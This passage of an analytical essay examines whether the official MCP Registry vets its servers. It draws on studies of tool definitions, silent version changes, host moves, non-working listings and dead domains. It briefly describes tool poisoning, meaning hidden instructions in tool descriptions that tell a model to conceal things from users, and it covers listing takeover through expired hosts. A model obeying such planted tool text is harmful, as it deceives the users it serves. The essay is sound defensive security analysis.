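GitHub's registry is the obvious example of curation, since it opened with servers that GitHub had picked by hand. But OX gives no reason for the block. A reviewer may have read the code, or GitHub may not have been accepting servers from unknown publishers. Refusing unknown publishers does protect users, but it would be little evidence of how well GitHub could review the full official catalogue.

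Companies downstream of the registry review servers themselves. OpenAI reviews plugins before they enter its directory for ChatGPT and Codex, and it runs automated checks on later changes to a plugin's MCP server before they go live. Its app review rules also allow it to reject or remove a plugin because of its server or tools. Anthropic's instructions for MCP connectors also mention a review, in which Anthropic removes link entries that the publisher does not own.

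HubSpot's *mcp server listing requirements* are stricter on paper. A server must pose a low risk of data theft and tool poisoning and have no unresolved critical or high-severity vulnerabilities at the time of review. Its address must also lead to an official server that the named platform owns or that the server's owner has explicitly delegated to the platform. A partner's connector to another company's server does not qualify. The official registry dropped its own, looser rule on addresses in November 2025.

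The maintainers could fairly reply that these directories are the outcome they predicted in the launch post, with each marketplace choosing servers for its own users. But developers submit their own servers to them, so Alice's weather server gets none of this scrutiny unless she applies.

The maintainers also rely on package registries, which cover a shrinking share of the catalogue. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135 servers in the official registry on 22 August 2026. Of these, 49.7% were available only as remote servers, up from 42.6% on 14 July. About half the catalogue therefore has no package for npm to scan, and the only outside review of those servers is whatever a subregistry, a host application's maker or an employer chooses to do.

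### A separate complaint about MCP's software kits

Most of OX's April report concerned a different problem. A host application starts a server on the user's own machine by running a command taken from its settings. OX objects that MCP's official developer kits run whatever command they receive without checking it. Outsiders may be able to run their own commands if an application lets them influence that setting. The company's headline figures of more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances refer to this problem, not to the registry.

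ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that Anthropic told OX this was "expected behavior". Anthropic rejected it as a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the settings file. It later revised its security policy to advise caution with servers that start this way. Whether or not this is a vulnerability, vetting the registry's entries would not fix an application that accepts commands from untrusted sources.

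The two disputes overlap in one of OX's proposals. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author also promotes his own security tool, lists four changes that OX proposed. Three concern how the kits run commands. The other is a marketplace standard that would require each server to have a security manifest signed by a developer of verified identity. According to the post, Anthropic declined all four. Even the marketplace standard would not require a central body to read every server's code.

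### What the registry gives reviewers

A subregistry that wants to review servers starts from the official registry's data. Kraishan copied all of that data in August 2026 and found 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. None of the records contained a tool definition, because the format has no field for one.

Reviewers can look for tool definitions outside the registry record. Kraishan fetched source code from GitHub for 14,353 servers and recovered 69,027 tool definitions. The remaining third of the registry had no code to scan, mostly because the entries had no working link to a repository. A reviewer could still download a package or connect to a remote server, but that takes more work than reading a record. The working group's doubts about publishing a list of tools were reasonable, but reviewers could still compare a list with the server's behaviour.

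The scan found no tool poisoning in the 14,353 servers. Kraishan searched for known patterns, such as instructions for the model to hide something from the user, so the scan could have missed disguised ones. The result still supports the maintainers' decision, because a simple official filter for such text would have had nothing to remove.

After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimated that about 7.6% of the scanned servers had a high-severity weakness, usually because they accepted network connections without proper access control. Those servers would stay listed under the moderation policy.

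Kraishan was more worried about servers that change under the same name. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51% had changed their description, packages or remote addresses. For 41%, at least one change was "silent", meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. The 41% includes every server whose publisher reworded its description, even to correct a typo, and those servers alone make up 36%.

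More seriously, 370 servers, or 4.2% of those with several versions, moved their remote address to a different host and kept their name. Kraishan does not call these moves malicious and expects most were routine. But a developer changing hosting companies would leave the same kind of record as an attacker who had taken over the listing, and MCP has no way to notify users who have already installed the server.

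The maintainers could answer that Kraishan found all 370 moves in the registry's own version history. A subregistry can likewise compare each new record with the last one and hold back any server whose host has changed until someone has checked it. This is a good answer for changes that publishers record, but it fails when a remote server's operator changes the code or the tools and keeps the same address, because nothing in the registry changes.

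Kraishan recommends storing tool definitions with each version, asking users to consent again when a server moves to a new host, and publishing a machine-readable comparison between versions. None of these measures would require the maintainers to judge whether a server is safe, so they could adopt all three without changing their division of work.

Reviewers who can't check everything could also reasonably use the version history to start with servers that had silent changes. Those servers had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. The changes probably don't cause the weaknesses, and careless development may explain both. GitHub stars, which users often treat as a sign of quality, had almost no correlation with the number of findings.

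Among the servers that changed, the median first change came on the day of first publication. Many of those developers were presumably fixing mistakes they noticed as soon as the entry went live. Even so, a subregistry that reviews only a server's first version will often have reviewed something that nobody uses any more.

### Listings that do not work

Afsar tested whether listed servers run, using a random sample of 400 from the official registry's 7,258 active npm servers that run on the user's machine. Those 7,258 servers make up about 30% of the registry, and the results don't carry over to remote servers or other package types. A program tried once to start each sampled server and exchange opening messages with it, without supplying passwords or making repairs.

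| Outcome | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a connection | 195 | 48.8% |
| Never started properly | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package unavailable | 2 | 0.5% |

The 48.8% is a lower bound on the share of servers that could run, since temporary faults counted as failures and the servers that required credentials may work with them. The 37.5% is harder to dismiss. With a sample of 400, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, and applying the figure to the whole group suggests that roughly 2,700 servers would fail the same test.

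Under the moderation policy, the maintainers remove servers that do not work. Either they apply that rule very rarely or they mean something narrower by it than Afsar's test. They would probably reply, as they do about moderation in general, that they have little capacity and depend on reports. But few people will bother to report a weather server that fails to start when they can install another one. Nearly all the packages were still on npm, so checking that a package exists would have caught almost none of these failures. Catching them requires running the servers, which the working group's charter excludes.

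Curation helped less than one might expect. Afsar ran the same program on 24 hand-picked reference and popular community servers, and 16 (66.7%) connected. The sample is small, so the true rate could be much higher or lower, and missing credentials may again have caused some of the failures.

None of the 2,766 tools on the servers that did run had a fatal error in its format. But 58.8% carried none of MCP's optional safety labels, which indicate things like whether a tool only reads data or can also delete it. Without these labels, a reviewer has to work out what each tool can do from its description or code. Even when labels are present, a reviewer would have to check them because the publisher writes them.

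For remote servers, OX Security published a second report in September 2026, covering 15,465 servers from the official registry, GitHub's registry and the marketplace of Cline, a coding agent. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that more than 2% of the 5,095 distinct host names, or a little over 100, no longer led anywhere. Some were unregistered and for sale, so a buyer could impersonate the server that used to be there without changing its registry entry.

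OX's figure pools the three catalogues, so it can't be attributed to the official one. The official registry alone held 16,548 servers by mid-July, according to Afsar, so OX's sample is also incomplete or fairly old. The finding is still credible because it doesn't depend on judging anyone's code. It is also easy to act on. Any subregistry, or the maintainers, could look up a few thousand host names every day and flag the dead ones, much as the early plans proposed for publishers' domains.

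The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) summarizes the same research as finding no marketplace vetting across the 15,465 servers. That is hard to reconcile with OX's own April report, in which GitHub's registry, one of the three sources, rejected the test server. Dead addresses show that nobody was keeping those listings up to date, but the servers may still have been examined when they were first listed.

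### What "official" suggests

The registry's name has become part of the argument. In May 2025, Gooding's article on the project called it an "Official MCP Metaregistry", a term that indicates the catalogue holds pointers to software and not the software itself. By the September launch it had become the MCP Registry, and most people now add "official" to distinguish it from other registries.

The maintainers added to the confusion by comparing the registry to an app store in the project's GitHub description. Both let people look up software and learn where to get it, but Apple and Google review apps before listing them, and someone who knows app stores only as a customer would expect the same of the registry. Padilla's comparison with the MusicBrainz database was much closer to how the registry works.

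Specialists have also misdescribed the registry. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) calls it the "Anthropic-curated Official MCP Registry", although its maintainers have refused to curate it from the beginning and Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation in December 2025. Sohail made this mistake despite taking data for the study directly from the registry's interface.

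OX Security advises readers to install servers only from "official" directories and verified sources, such as "the official GitHub MCP Registry". GitHub's registry is the one that blocked OX's test server. A reader who remembers only "official" and searches for it could easily end up at registry.modelcontextprotocol.io, where nobody has picked the servers.

The maintainers can fairly answer that their documentation explains what the registry does not do. But the people most likely to misread "official" are users who see the word in a product or in security advice, and they have little reason to read documentation written for publishers and developers.

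It is unclear how many users make this mistake. Two careless phrases, one from a researcher and one from a security company, show that informed people can blur the difference, but they can't replace asking users what they think a listing means. The obvious remedy, the "verified" mark that UpGuard wanted, also carries a risk. If the mark meant only that the publisher controls a name, some users would surely think somebody had checked the code.
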